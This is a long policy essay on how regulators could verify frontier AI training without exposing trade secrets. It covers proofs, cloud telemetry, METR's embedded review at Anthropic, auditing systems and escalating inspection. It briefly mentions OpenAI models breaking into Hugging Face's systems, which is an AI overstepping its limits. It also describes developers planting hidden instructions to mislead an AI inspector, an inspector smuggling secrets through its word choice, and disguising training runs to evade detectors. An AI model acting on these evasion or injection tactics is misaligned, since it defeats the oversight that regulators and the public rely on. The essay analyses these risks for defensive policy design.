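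A host with a fake could preload the detectors to match it. To prevent this, the host prepares two sets of detectors, which should be identical, and the inspector decides at random which set goes behind which object. If the host prepares both sets for a genuine warhead, the fake produces an image every time. If the host prepares one set for the fake, the inspector puts that set behind the genuine warhead half the time, and an image appears. The chance of escaping detection for ten rounds is then (1/2)^10, or about 1 in 1,000.

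Random variation could also reveal something about the warhead. Neutron counts fluctuate, and a count of 450 would normally fluctuate more than a count of 300. The host therefore makes the preloaded counts fluctuate in the same way, so that the total in every detector varies by about 32, the square root of 1,000, whatever the warhead contains.

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues demonstrated the method in 2016 with arrangements of metal cubes instead of warheads. It protects the host's secret only if the host follows the procedure. If the objects differ, or the host makes a mistake with the preloading, the detectors show part of the secret. This gives the host a reason not to cheat, but an honest mistake could also be damaging.

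Minimal disclosure suits this problem because the inspectors have almost nothing else to discover. The treaty requires the destruction of a certain number of warheads, and the inspectors need to know only whether each one is real. With AI training, the regulator may not yet know what it should worry about. A fuller look is worthwhile when:

P(new danger) × P(action) × harm avoided > increase in P(leak) × harm from the leak

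Here P(action) is the chance that inspectors see a danger, recognise it and act. In an invented example, one run in twenty contains a new danger that would cost $10 billion, and inspection raises the chance of a $20 billion leak by 0.6 percentage points. The added leak risk costs $120 million on average. Inspectors who act on 58 percent of new dangers avoid $290 million of harm on average, so the inspection is worthwhile. If they act on only 9 percent, they avoid $45 million, and the regulator would do better to accept a proof. The example shows why good security and good inspectors matter as much as the choice between a proof and an inspection.

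### Trade secrets in a regulator's hands

A government can compel companies on its territory to show it secrets that a rival state would never show it. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) is the leading American case on what the government may then do with such secrets. To sell a pesticide, Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency safety data that it said had cost more than $23 million to produce. In 1978 Congress allowed the agency to use one company's data when considering another's application and to disclose much of the safety data to the public. Monsanto argued that the government was taking its property.

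The Supreme Court agreed that a trade secret can be property under the Constitution, which requires the government to pay for property it takes. But whether the government had taken Monsanto's property depended on what it had promised when the company submitted its data. From 1972 to 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for data that a company marked as trade secrets, so using or disclosing those data in breach of the guarantee could be a taking. The law gave no such guarantee before 1972, and after 1978 Monsanto knew the new terms when it chose to submit data in exchange for permission to sell. Even for data submitted in the protected years, Monsanto could seek compensation but could not block the disclosure.

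The ruling gives lawmakers considerable freedom if they set the terms early. They could require a developer to describe its training methods before selling a model, and specify in advance which officials may read the description and what those officials may publish. They would have much less freedom to promise secrecy now and publish later. The remedy is the weak point for a developer, because rivals would still know its training method even if money can make up for its lost profits.

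It is less clear how the ruling applies to a model that a developer uses only internally. The Court relied on the fact that Monsanto received the right to sell a hazardous product in return. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), it refused to treat the ordinary sale of raisins as a special government benefit of this kind. A developer that sells nothing could argue that it has received no benefit in return for its secrets. Lawmakers could reduce the risk by letting inspectors read the methods but barring publication.

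### What METR saw at Anthropic

Confidential inspection gives people or systems access to secret material on the condition that they not pass it on. The most thorough recent example was voluntary. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

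METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up of 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

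A regulator that checked only training compute could therefore have missed the change. Public tests might not have revealed it either. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the scores of released models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. He thinks the scores of unreleased models, which METR could see, rule out that explanation.

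The public cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and the report explains that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

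Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a plausible safety reason, since a leaked method could speed up a race that Anthropic's chief executive wants to slow down. The same information would help competitors take Anthropic's customers. Safety and profit are both reasons to make these redactions, so an outsider can't tell how much each motivated Anthropic.

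Like a regulator that has received a proof, readers of the redacted report have a conclusion without most of the evidence behind it. But outsiders cannot repeat METR's assessment, whereas anyone can rerun the program that checks a proof. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR did, however, answer a question that nobody knows how to express as a predicate.

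METR's access also showed that a yes-or-no answer can leave out important information. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic described the speed-up that AI gave its research as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. A cryptographic proof that this indicator was below 2 would have been valid, but it would not have shown how close the indicator was to 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had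 already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Inspectors can also catch poor reasoning about true data. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found its evidence inadequate, although it agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since. One fault was a summary of a staff survey that counted one missing answer as a "no". A predicate that counted everyone who had not answered "yes" as a "no" would have repeated the mistake and still produced a valid proof.

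The arrangement had weaknesses that a law could address. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of its team had also discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Bot Mutiny reports all three facts from METR's own disclosures. If the offer had come from one of Anthropic's rivals, a team member who accepted it could easily have spread Anthropic's methods without acting dishonestly.

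### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic now plans to make such access routine. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators who would check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun doing this with METR, was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with others. It said that it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of compute and training, was commercially sensitive.

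Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). It encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). Because the evaluators work on the company's laptops, they don't have to store its secrets elsewhere, which also addresses much of the worry that hackers could steal them from a regulator.

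The terms have improved. When METR assessed the risks of AI agents inside four companies in early 2026, the companies decided which non-public information it could disclose, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic could veto publication of a later review, though Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that it redacted nothing. Under the new plan, as Сизов describes it, Anthropic has no veto and can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, including customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

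Even a narrow category can contain the most important evidence. If a new danger came from a model's architecture, METR could warn people but might not be able to explain why. Anthropic had a similar difficulty with an earlier jump in capability, which it attributed to human researchers rather than AI assistance. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company's admission that its most direct evidence was also the hardest to substantiate publicly, because the details were "research-sensitive". The assessment published in November had looser terms than the plan, since Anthropic could redact anything not already public.

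Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR can be a real check. He argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. He also quotes METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. He thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

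The most damaging objection is that the evaluators lack authority. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but a bank cannot make its examiners leave. Legislation could give evaluators that authority by making access compulsory and barring them from working for the companies they assess. It could also let people outside METR read the full assessment without releasing it to the public. Mowshowitz accepts that some redactions were necessary to get the assessment at all, but he wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read the full version.

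Evaluators would need competence as well as access and authority. EconoTimes quotes Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, as saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter too. Repeatable tests would also help protect confidentiality, because a second team could run them and compare results without either team publishing what it saw.

### What cloud providers already know

A regulator can learn a good deal about training runs without sending anyone into a laboratory. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines the records that cloud providers keep for business reasons. Providers track which chips a customer rented and for how long so they can send a bill, and they measure power use and network traffic to keep their machines running. They can do both without looking at the customer's code or data.

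The billing records are enough for a rough calculation:

training compute ≤ chips × operations per second per chip × seconds

Suppose the developer in the running example rented 10,000 chips for 55 days, and no chip of that type can perform more than 2 × 10^15 operations a second. The chips could have performed at most 9.5 × 10^25 operations, which is below the cap. The invoice would show that nothing the developer ran on those chips broke the rule, without requiring a cryptographic proof or revealing anything about the model. At a more realistic 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the chips would have performed 1.9 × 10^25, which is consistent with the declared run of 1.8 × 10^25.

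The estimate becomes less conclusive as a developer rents more chips. Heim and colleagues wrote that a run of 10^26 operations would need around 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days, running at 34 percent of capacity. That number looks too high, because the H100 peaks at about 10^15 operations a second in the usual format for training, so 38,000 chips would be enough under the same assumptions. A customer with 60,000 chips could have broken the cap, trained several smaller models or served users, and the bill would look the same.

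To tell these apart, a provider has to classify workloads. Heim and colleagues cited classifiers that identified types of AI workload with 95 percent accuracy, but warned that even a 5 percent error rate might be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. Their classifier uses nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. It relies on the fact that chips use more energy when they adjust a model's parameters than when they only run the model.

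False alarms are still a problem because secret training runs are rare. The classifier missed 1.1 percent of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of other workloads. At those rates, if a provider ran 10,000 workloads and 10 were secret training runs, the classifier would catch nearly all 10 but also wrongly flag about 306 others. Its alarms would help a regulator decide whom to question, but they would be poor evidence of a violation.

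The researchers also tried to fool their own classifier, for instance by mixing training with other work or imitating cryptocurrency mining. Its accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent on the hardest disguises. Their largest tests used eight chips, far fewer than a frontier run uses, and a company that owns its chips could falsify the readings unless the hardware prevented it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that a regulator should assume that one actor may have split a large run into workloads that appear to come from many separate customers.

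Measuring a data centre's electricity use from outside the chips would avoid relying on the chips' own readings. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) develops a detector that tracks the repeating pattern training produces in power use, even as its timing drifts, and estimates what it would cost an operator to defeat the detector. The researchers had no real measurements, so they tested it on simulated data.

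These records are less private than they seem. Rahman and Tajdari cite an experiment in which researchers worked out the structure of a neural network from the magnetic field around a chip's power cable. Readings taken once a second are much coarser, but a regulator that asked for finer ones to catch disguised training might also learn about the model's architecture. Heim and colleagues also warn that some technical data could expose details of a customer's work. Providers would need limits on how finely they measure and how long they keep the results.

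These records also cannot show which data a developer used or what its model learned. They work best for checking the size of a run, as compute proofs do, so they could replace some of those proofs but not inspectors. The table compares the main options for a regulator that wants to know more than a bill shows.

| Method | Information gained | Who gains it | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | Whether the committed records satisfy the predicate | The regulator, or anyone who has the proof file | Public parts of the statement, such as the total compute or the model's approximate size |
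| Attestation | What a chip or secure processor ran, or a signed total | Anyone who trusts the hardware and its vendor | Details in the signed statement, and the protected data if someone breaks into the processor |
| Confidential inspection | Whatever inspectors see and understand, including things nobody asked about | Inspectors see the evidence; the public gets their conclusions and any evidence left unredacted | Methods that inspectors remember, files that they copy, and clues in what they publish |
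| Public reporting | Whatever the law requires or the developer volunteers | Everyone, including rivals and foreign states | Everything in the report, permanently, and anything that experts can infer from it |

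## Asking new questions about records fixed in advance

An inspector inside a laboratory can change her questions as she learns. A developer can give a regulator some of that freedom without letting anyone in. The developer commits to its records now, and the regulator decides later what to ask about them. The developer cannot then rewrite the records to suit the question, and a zero-knowledge proof of the answer hides everything else.

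The ability to ask new questions about fixed records weakens one premise of the argument against minimal disclosure, that the statements a regulator has asked a developer to prove don't cover risks the regulator didn't anticipate. If the regulator can still ask about a 2026 training run in 2029, it has three more years to think of those risks.

How much this helps depends on what the parties leave open. They may agree on a question with a blank in it. For example, a developer might agree to prove whether any run exceeded X operations, for whatever X the regulator later names. A broader agreement would let the regulator write a new predicate, such as "reinforcement learning used at most a tenth of the operations". Open-ended looking needs no predicate; the official who came across training exercises while adding up a total was not testing for them. Cryptographers have designed systems that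 support both kinds of agreement, but they cannot do the same for open-ended looking, because a proof needs a statement to prove.

### Committing to the data and the model

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes ZkAudit, a system that accepts new predicates. The developer first publishes a commitment to each item of training data. It then uses random numbers from a public source to set the order of the data in training, because a developer that chose the order itself could secretly change how the model responds to particular inputs. The developer proves that it calculated each training step correctly and publishes a commitment to the finished weights.

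The second stage can begin at any time afterwards. Someone sends the developer an audit function F, a program that takes the data and weights as input. The developer runs F privately and publishes the result with a proof. The proof also shows that the weights match the commitment, so the developer can't substitute a better-behaved model.

Suppose that a year after an image model was trained, a photographer discovers that it imitates her work. A developer that had never heard of her could not have prepared a check for her photographs. With ZkAudit, she could send a function that compares one of her photographs with every training image. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues ran a similar check on 1,020 pictures of flowers for $108. They also tested whether a film recommender ranked a film lower than the recommender's own scores implied. An estimate accurate to five percentage points cost 42 cents, and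 one accurate to one percentage point cost $10.59. In their most expensive audit, which cost $8,456, they retrained the recommender to see how a change in its inputs would have altered its recommendations.

Such audits would cost far more for a large language model. The training data in the running example would fill about 15 billion documents of 1,000 tokens each. The flower check cost ten cents per item, and at that rate, comparing one text with every document would cost $1.5 billion, about 60 times the cost of the chip time for the training run. The developer would also have to prove that it trained the model on the committed data, which nobody can yet do at that scale. A regulator could skip this proof and ask only about the data, but then it would not know whether the developer had used them to train the model.

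ZkAudit also reveals the model's architecture and doesn't protect against someone corrupting the training data before the developer commits to it. The developer can refuse a question too. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues point out that an audit function could print the training data, in which case the developer may choose not to take part. Letting the developer refuse is reasonable in a voluntary audit, but a law would have to specify who decides when a question would reveal too much. Since the function isn't secret, a judge or an independent expert could examine it and hear both sides without seeing the developer's records.

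### Choosing the test after the model is fixed

Liang and colleagues leave much less open and get a far cheaper proof in return. Their system, zkLLMPoT, proves how a finished language model scores on a test:

1. The auditor chooses the objective, meaning the way to calculate the score, and the range of acceptable scores. The developer turns the objective and the model's architecture into a circuit.
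2. The developer commits to the model's weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test sequences and sends them to the developer.
4. The developer runs the model on them and commits to the score and to the intermediate results of each layer.
5. Working from the last layer back to the first, the developer uses the sumcheck protocol to turn a claim about each layer's output into claims about its input and its weights.
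6. The auditor checks that these claims link up, that they match the commitments, and that the score is in the acceptable range.

The auditor settles the objective before the developer commits to the weights and chooses only the test sequences afterwards, so the auditor can supply new inputs but not a new predicate. An auditor who had agreed to measure how well the model predicts medical text could choose new medical texts, but could not ask instead how the developer had trained the model. Choosing the sequences late still prevents a common form of cheating, because the developer cannot tune the model to a test it hasn't seen. Volkswagen's engineers could write software to recognise the emissions test only because they knew the test in advance.

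Under the agreed form, the objective can be the ordinary loss, the difference in loss between two sets of texts as a check of fairness, or the loss on a single passage, which tends to be low if the model has memorised it. The developer commits to the weights only once and can reuse the commitment in later audits. The mathematics seems to allow a regulator to return a year later with a new objective for the same weights, though the developer would have to agree to it or be legally obliged to answer.

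Producing a proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking the proof takes less than half a second. Committing to the weights of the smaller models takes another 138 to 206 seconds. These times are for a passage of 512 tokens, about a page of text. A test of 10 million tokens contains about 19,500 such passages, so proving the 13-billion-parameter model's score would take about a month on one chip, or seven hours on a hundred. A large developer could easily do this, and the method would suit a limit on pretraining loss like the one OpenAI's chief scientist proposed.

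The times are less certain than they look because Liang and colleagues did not time a complete proof for a real model. They measured the main operations separately on an Nvidia A100 chip, using made-up numbers in tables of the right size, and added up the results. The totals cover only those operations.

A more basic limitation is that the proof covers only the finished model, so it cannot show that a training run stayed below 10^26 operations or what data the developer used. The proof also applies to a copy whose weights the developer has rounded to integers, and somebody would have to check separately that customers are using the committed model. The auditor learns the score itself, not only whether it is acceptable. The researchers assume that the auditor follows the procedure, but even then the auditor can learn something private, for example by asking for the loss on one person's messages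 and looking for signs that the developer had trained on them.

### Rules that change on the chip

Regulators could also change their questions by updating the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, which can read everything that enters or leaves the chip. This guarantee processor could sign statements about what the chip has done or block work that breaks a rule. It would need new software regularly, perhaps every three months, and would disable the chip if the owner didn't install it.

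States that had agreed on a cap of 10^26 operations could use these updates to keep up with better algorithms. If training efficiency grows sixfold a year, they could lower the cap to 6.4 × 10^25 after three months and keep lowering it with each update, without negotiating new treaties.

Each change to the rules would still require agreement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that every approver, probably a major state or bloc of states, should have to sign an update, which would expire after about three months. If the approvers could not agree on the next update, a majority could extend the existing rules, so no single state could shut down everybody's chips by refusing to sign.

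Unanimity makes it hard for a few states to use the rules for their own political ends. But it also lets the state least worried about a danger block a rule against it. If each of five approvers has an independent 90 percent chance of supporting a change, all five support it 59 percent of the time. With ten approvers, the figure is 35 percent. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a looser arrangement in which any k of n parties can approve an update.

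It also explains when updates need to be compulsory. If the chips only sign statements about how their owner uses them, updates can be voluntary, because each statement identifies which version of the rules it was made under. A regulator that receives a statement made under the old rules can ask for a new one. If the chips are supposed to enforce the rules, updates must be compulsory, since an owner who disliked a new rule would otherwise keep the old software.

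Some protections against abuse would make the rules harder to correct. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes letting authorities irrevocably approve certain uses of the chips, such as running a model they have confirmed to be safe. If the model turned out to be dangerous, no update could stop the chips from running it.

Updated rules also differ from ZkAudit because they apply only to what the chips do next. They can't be used to check last year's training runs unless the hardware kept a record. A guarantee processor can't detect how people use the results of a computation. A model that searches software for security flaws may perform the same operations whether its user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them.

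### Recording first and judging later

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes a design for rival states that separates recording evidence from evaluating it. Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, published the design as a working draft to invite criticism. He argues that total training compute reveals little about whether a developer obeys other rules, such as a requirement that models reason in human-readable text. He would therefore record enough to identify every piece of work the chips do and let the verifier decide later what to look for.

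Splitters in the network cables would copy the traffic between the AI chips and the outside world and send it to simple devices that hash it. Only the hashes would leave the building, while the developer kept the data. Later, the verifier would pick some of the hashes at random, and the developer would have to enter the matching data into a sealed set of computers inside its own data centre. The set would include at least three systems, one that the developer's country trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one that a third party trusts. Each system would repeat the recorded computation and check it against the rules, and a result could leave only if the systems agreed.

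The verifier could also examine old records with newer software. A cheater would then have to guess what future software would look for, which is much harder than evading a known test. Unlike ZkAudit, the sealed computers could run programs too complicated for a practical zero-knowledge proof. But the developer would have to let computers built by a rival state process its secrets, and both sides would have to guard the equipment. Cankaya would switch to zero-knowledge proofs if they became efficient enough.

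As with sampled training steps, random checks find common things far more easily than rare ones. A verifier that makes 3,000 checks has a 95 percent chance of finding a practice that appears in 0.1 percent of the recorded work, but only a 0.03 percent chance if it appears in one piece of work in ten million. Sampling old records is therefore useful for investigating a developer's habits, but it is unlikely to find a single dangerous experiment unless the verifier has other evidence of where to look.

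The design is also better at recording how people use models than how developers train them. Prompts and answers travel over ordinary network connections, but chips training a model together exchange far more data. To record training, the verifier would need much faster equipment or a secure perimeter around the entire cluster.

### What each answer gives away

A yes-or-no answer has only two possible values, so it reveals at most one bit. But a regulator that can choose each question in light of the last answer learns quickly. Suppose it knows only that the run in the example used between 10^24 and 10^28 operations, and it halves the remaining range of exponents each time:

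| Question | Answer | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| Did the run use more than 10^26 operations? | No | 10^24 to 10^26 |
| More than 10^25? | Yes | 10^25 to 10^26 |
| More than 3.16 × 10^25? | No | 10^25 to 3.16 × 10^25 |
| More than 1.78 × 10^25? | Yes | 1.78 × 10^25 to 3.16 × 10^25 |

Each question halves the remaining range on a logarithmic scale. If the range initially spans a factor of 10,000, it spans a factor of 10^(4/2^n) after n questions, which is 1.78 for four questions and 1.02 for nine. A developer that agreed to nine harmless-looking proofs would have disclosed its training compute to within 2 percent. If the regulator had instead fixed four thresholds in advance, evenly spaced on the same scale, the remaining range would have spanned a factor of 6.3.

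These answers also make late questions useful for discovery, because a regulator needs the approximate total to notice a gain in efficiency. Everything the regulator learns about the developer's compute is a loss of secrecy for the developer, so no choice of questions can avoid the trade-off.

A limit on the number of questions at least limits how much private information the answers can reveal. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a system in which an AI auditor inspects private files and gives one of four answers: true, false, unsure or error. Each answer reveals at most two bits, so a limit of 40 questions per session caps the leak at 80 bits. The example model's weights contain 3.2 × 10^12 bits, so extracting them at this rate would take 40 billion sessions.

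The same limit on questions protects short secrets such as training methods much less than large ones such as weights, even though competitors could use either just as profitably. If a method's secret is ten settings, each with 256 possible values, it fits into exactly 80 bits. Even a single bit can be valuable if it confirms that a rival's unusual approach works.

A limit per session is also too weak if sessions can be repeated. Four sessions could in principle reveal a 256-bit encryption key, and several regulators could pool their answers. The limit would have to cover everyone who can ask about the same records, for as long as the records exist.

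The limit on the number of questions makes each one valuable to the regulator. Forty questions over ten years come to four a year, and a regulator that used them all on routine checks would have none left when a new danger appeared. In Rowstron's system the developer sets the limit. This makes sense for a company that lets a possible buyer inspect its code, but a company under investigation would have a reason to set the limit too low. A law could set one allowance for routine questions and another for emergencies. It could also require the regulator to put the same question to every developer, which would make it harder to harass one company but would also rule out the follow-up questions from which the regulator would learn the most.

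Cost would also discourage excessive questioning. Scaramuzza and colleagues conclude that full zero-knowledge audits suit occasional questions on demand. They prefer sampling for checking a large, continuous flow of activity, and secure hardware where the parties are willing to trust it.

### What late questions cannot reach

A regulator can ask only about what somebody recorded, and a developer can't record everything. Saving the example model's weights after each of its million training steps would take 400 petabytes. Saving them after every thousandth step would take 400 terabytes, or several times that with the other values needed to resume training. The developer would then have to repeat about 1.8 × 10^22 operations, a thousandth of the run, to recover the steps between two saved copies.

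Repeating a computation exactly requires a record of everything that affects the arithmetic. For a model in use, Cankaya lists the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how the chips divided the work, and how many requests they processed together. That last number changes constantly. If the developer doesn't log it, a repeated computation may give slightly different results, and a mismatch will no longer show that the record was false.

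Allowing questions to be asked later also gives developers a reason to keep fewer records. A company that fears embarrassing questions in 2029 can avoid answering many of them by logging less in 2026. Lawmakers would therefore have to specify a minimum record before knowing what anyone would want to ask. This still requires foresight, but less than writing the predicate, because someone who has no idea which danger will emerge can still guess that the training data, code and saved weights will help to investigate it.

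Any plausible record of a training run will leave out some evidence, such as why researchers abandoned a method, what ran on an undeclared cluster, or what a customer did with the model's answers. The committed data may also be false from the start. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues note that a complete audit of Twitter's recommendations would need separate proofs that the input data were valid and that the company had prepared them correctly for the model.

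The hardest case is a danger in the records that nobody thinks to ask about. More time helps here. Suppose that each year there is a 20 percent chance that someone thinks of the right question. The chance that someone has done so after t years is:

P(asked) = 1 − 0.8^t

This is 49 percent after three years and 67 percent after five. It would stay at zero if the predicate were fixed before the run and the regulator could ask no later questions. New questions often come from incidents elsewhere. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, for instance, a regulator with this power could have asked every other developer whether its committed logs showed a similar attempt. But a danger that stays hidden for three years may cause harm before anyone asks about it.

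### Inspectors that are also programs

The sealed computers in Cankaya's design could run an AI model that reads and assesses the records. The model could look through far more material than a human team. The operators could wipe its memory afterwards, which would remove the risk of a human inspector taking a training method to her next job. Because the model reads the records themselves, it might also notice something nobody had asked about.

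Rowstron tested an AI auditor on the published code of 21 computer science papers, treating the code as private. A second AI system broke broad questions, such as whether the code did what the paper described, into simpler ones for the auditor. When Rowstron paired the code with the wrong papers, the system reported a mismatch every time. When he ran it on his own unfinished project, it detected that his code lacked the limit on questions that his draft described. This is a gain over a fixed rule, because no one knows how to write "does this code do what the paper describes?" as an ordinary predicate.

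The system was less reliable on looser questions, which asked whether each project's code was complete, whether it was good enough for everyday use, and whether its cryptography was correct. The answers should not depend on which paper the auditor's partner has read, yet 18 of the 63 changed when Rowstron supplied the wrong papers. He thinks these were mostly borderline cases. The experiment did not test secrecy, because he only simulated the secure processor and used a Google model that ran outside it.

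A dishonest developer could try to manipulate an AI inspector by hiding instructions in the developer's own files, such as an order to ignore faults. Rowstron accepts that he cannot prevent this, but his system keeps a signed record of every file the inspector reads, so the attempt would leave evidence that a court could use. This might deter a company but would do less to deter a government. Cankaya also lists resistance to hidden instructions as an unsolved problem, along with the inspectors' accuracy and the possibility that a model hides malicious behaviour in ordinary-looking output.

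Even a perfect inspector could not report a surprise if it could answer only yes or no. Letting it write freely would solve this but allow a much larger leak. A 100-word report has about 600 characters. With 27 possible characters in each position, it could carry about 2,900 bits, some 36 times Rowstron's cap for an entire session. Someone who had tampered with the inspector could hide a training method in its choice of words.

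A fixed list of messages would be a reasonable compromise. A choice among 64 messages reveals at most six bits, and one message could mean that the inspector had found something unusual that the others didn't cover. The report could also identify the relevant hashes, as Cankaya suggests for data that appear to break a rule. The regulator would then know which records to ask about and could write a new predicate for them without having seen their contents.

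How well this worked would depend on the inspector's criteria for what is unusual. A model that had learned from last year's training runs might flag every new method, most of them harmless, or miss a dangerous one that closely resembled the old ones. Its designers could update it and rerun it on the same records, but only after they realised it had missed something.

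## When a proof should give way to fuller disclosure

If an AI inspector flags a record as unusual, somebody has to decide whether people may look at it. Bamberger and colleagues describe a "verification dilemma", in which a company must either reveal far more than the fact it wants to prove or leave the fact unproved. A regulator can ease this dilemma by starting with a proof and asking for more only after a trigger, which is an event or finding that entitles it to see more. Escalation is the move from a proof to fuller disclosure.

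### Four levels of access

A law could set up escalation in many ways. This table sketches one with four levels.

| Level | What opens it | Who decides | What the regulator sees | How it closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | Every training run | Nobody, since the law always requires it | Whether the committed records satisfy the predicate | The proof passes and the developer accounts for its other chip time |
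| Reported quantities | A fixed schedule, or a signal that the proof doesn't explain | An official, under published criteria | Total operations, their split between stages of training, and test results | The figures explain the signal, or 30 days pass without a request for more |
| Confidential inspection | A signal that the figures don't explain, a serious incident, or a random draw | An independent panel | Logs, code and training methods, on the developer's premises | The inspectors report their conclusions and leave without copies |
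| Full records | Evidence of a violation, or of serious and imminent danger | A court | Anything the developer committed to, including data and weights | The court's order expires and the regulator deletes its copies |

Suppose the developer in the running example proves that its run stayed below 10^26 operations and then releases the model. The model performs as well on public tests as older models that took about 1.1 × 10^26 operations to train. The proof doesn't explain this, so an official asks how many operations the training used. The developer reports 1.8 × 10^25 for pretraining and 1.8 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning. The developer has obeyed the cap, but its training is more than five times as efficient as the regulator had assumed.

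The figures don't show where the efficiency came from, so the official asks the panel to send inspectors. They read the logs and find that an earlier model wrote most of the reinforcement learning tasks and graded the answers, with hardly any human review. No rule forbids this. The inspectors report the practice without describing the tasks, and the regulator starts drafting a rule about it. The case never reaches a court because the developer has done nothing unlawful. It would have gone to court if the inspectors had found an undeclared second run in the logs.

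In this story, the regulator makes its discovery from the quantities and the inspection. Full records would mainly help it prove a violation, since a court needs evidence that both sides can examine. The regulator is also somewhat lucky, because if the developer had kept the model for internal use, no public test would have prompted the official to ask for anything. Lawmakers could avoid relying on such luck by making developers report the total for every run on a fixed schedule. Developers would lose some secrecy, but a total reveals much less than the method behind it.

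Each level of disclosure also needs a way to end. Otherwise, one odd test result could give officials access to a developer's logs for years.

### Triggers written in advance

Lawmakers could list the triggers in advance. For example, they could send in inspectors whenever reinforcement learning used more than a fifth of a run's operations. A program can check this condition, and a developer could prove in zero knowledge that its run fell below the limit. But such a trigger is itself a predicate, so it catches only the signs that somebody foresaw, and escalation is supposed to make up for that weakness. The developer in the story spent about 9 percent of its operations on reinforcement learning, so this trigger would have missed the practice that the inspectors found.

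The think tank IFP proposed "if-then" rules of this kind in August 2026. The government would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a developer crossed one, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to safety research or to serving customers. IFP hopes that people who disagree about how far automation will go could still agree on thresholds, presumably because sceptics expect nobody to reach them. But IFP also thinks policymakers are poorly equipped to measure or forecast these changes, and choosing good thresholds would require both.

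A trigger for fuller disclosure can be broader than a rule, because a false alarm leads to an inspection rather than a fine. Lawmakers could require an inspection whenever a developer's models improve twice as fast as usual, whatever the cause. This would take less foresight than writing a rule about a particular training method, but the trigger would still miss a danger that arrived without a jump in test scores.

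### Inspection by lot

A random inspection needs no foresight at all. Suppose a regulator draws lots every month, and each developer has a 5 percent chance of an inspection. The chance of at least one inspection in a year is:

1 − 0.95^12 ≈ 46 percent

With ten developers, the regulator would carry out about six inspections a year. If each took as much work as METR's assessment of Anthropic, the programme would need three or four full-time inspectors.

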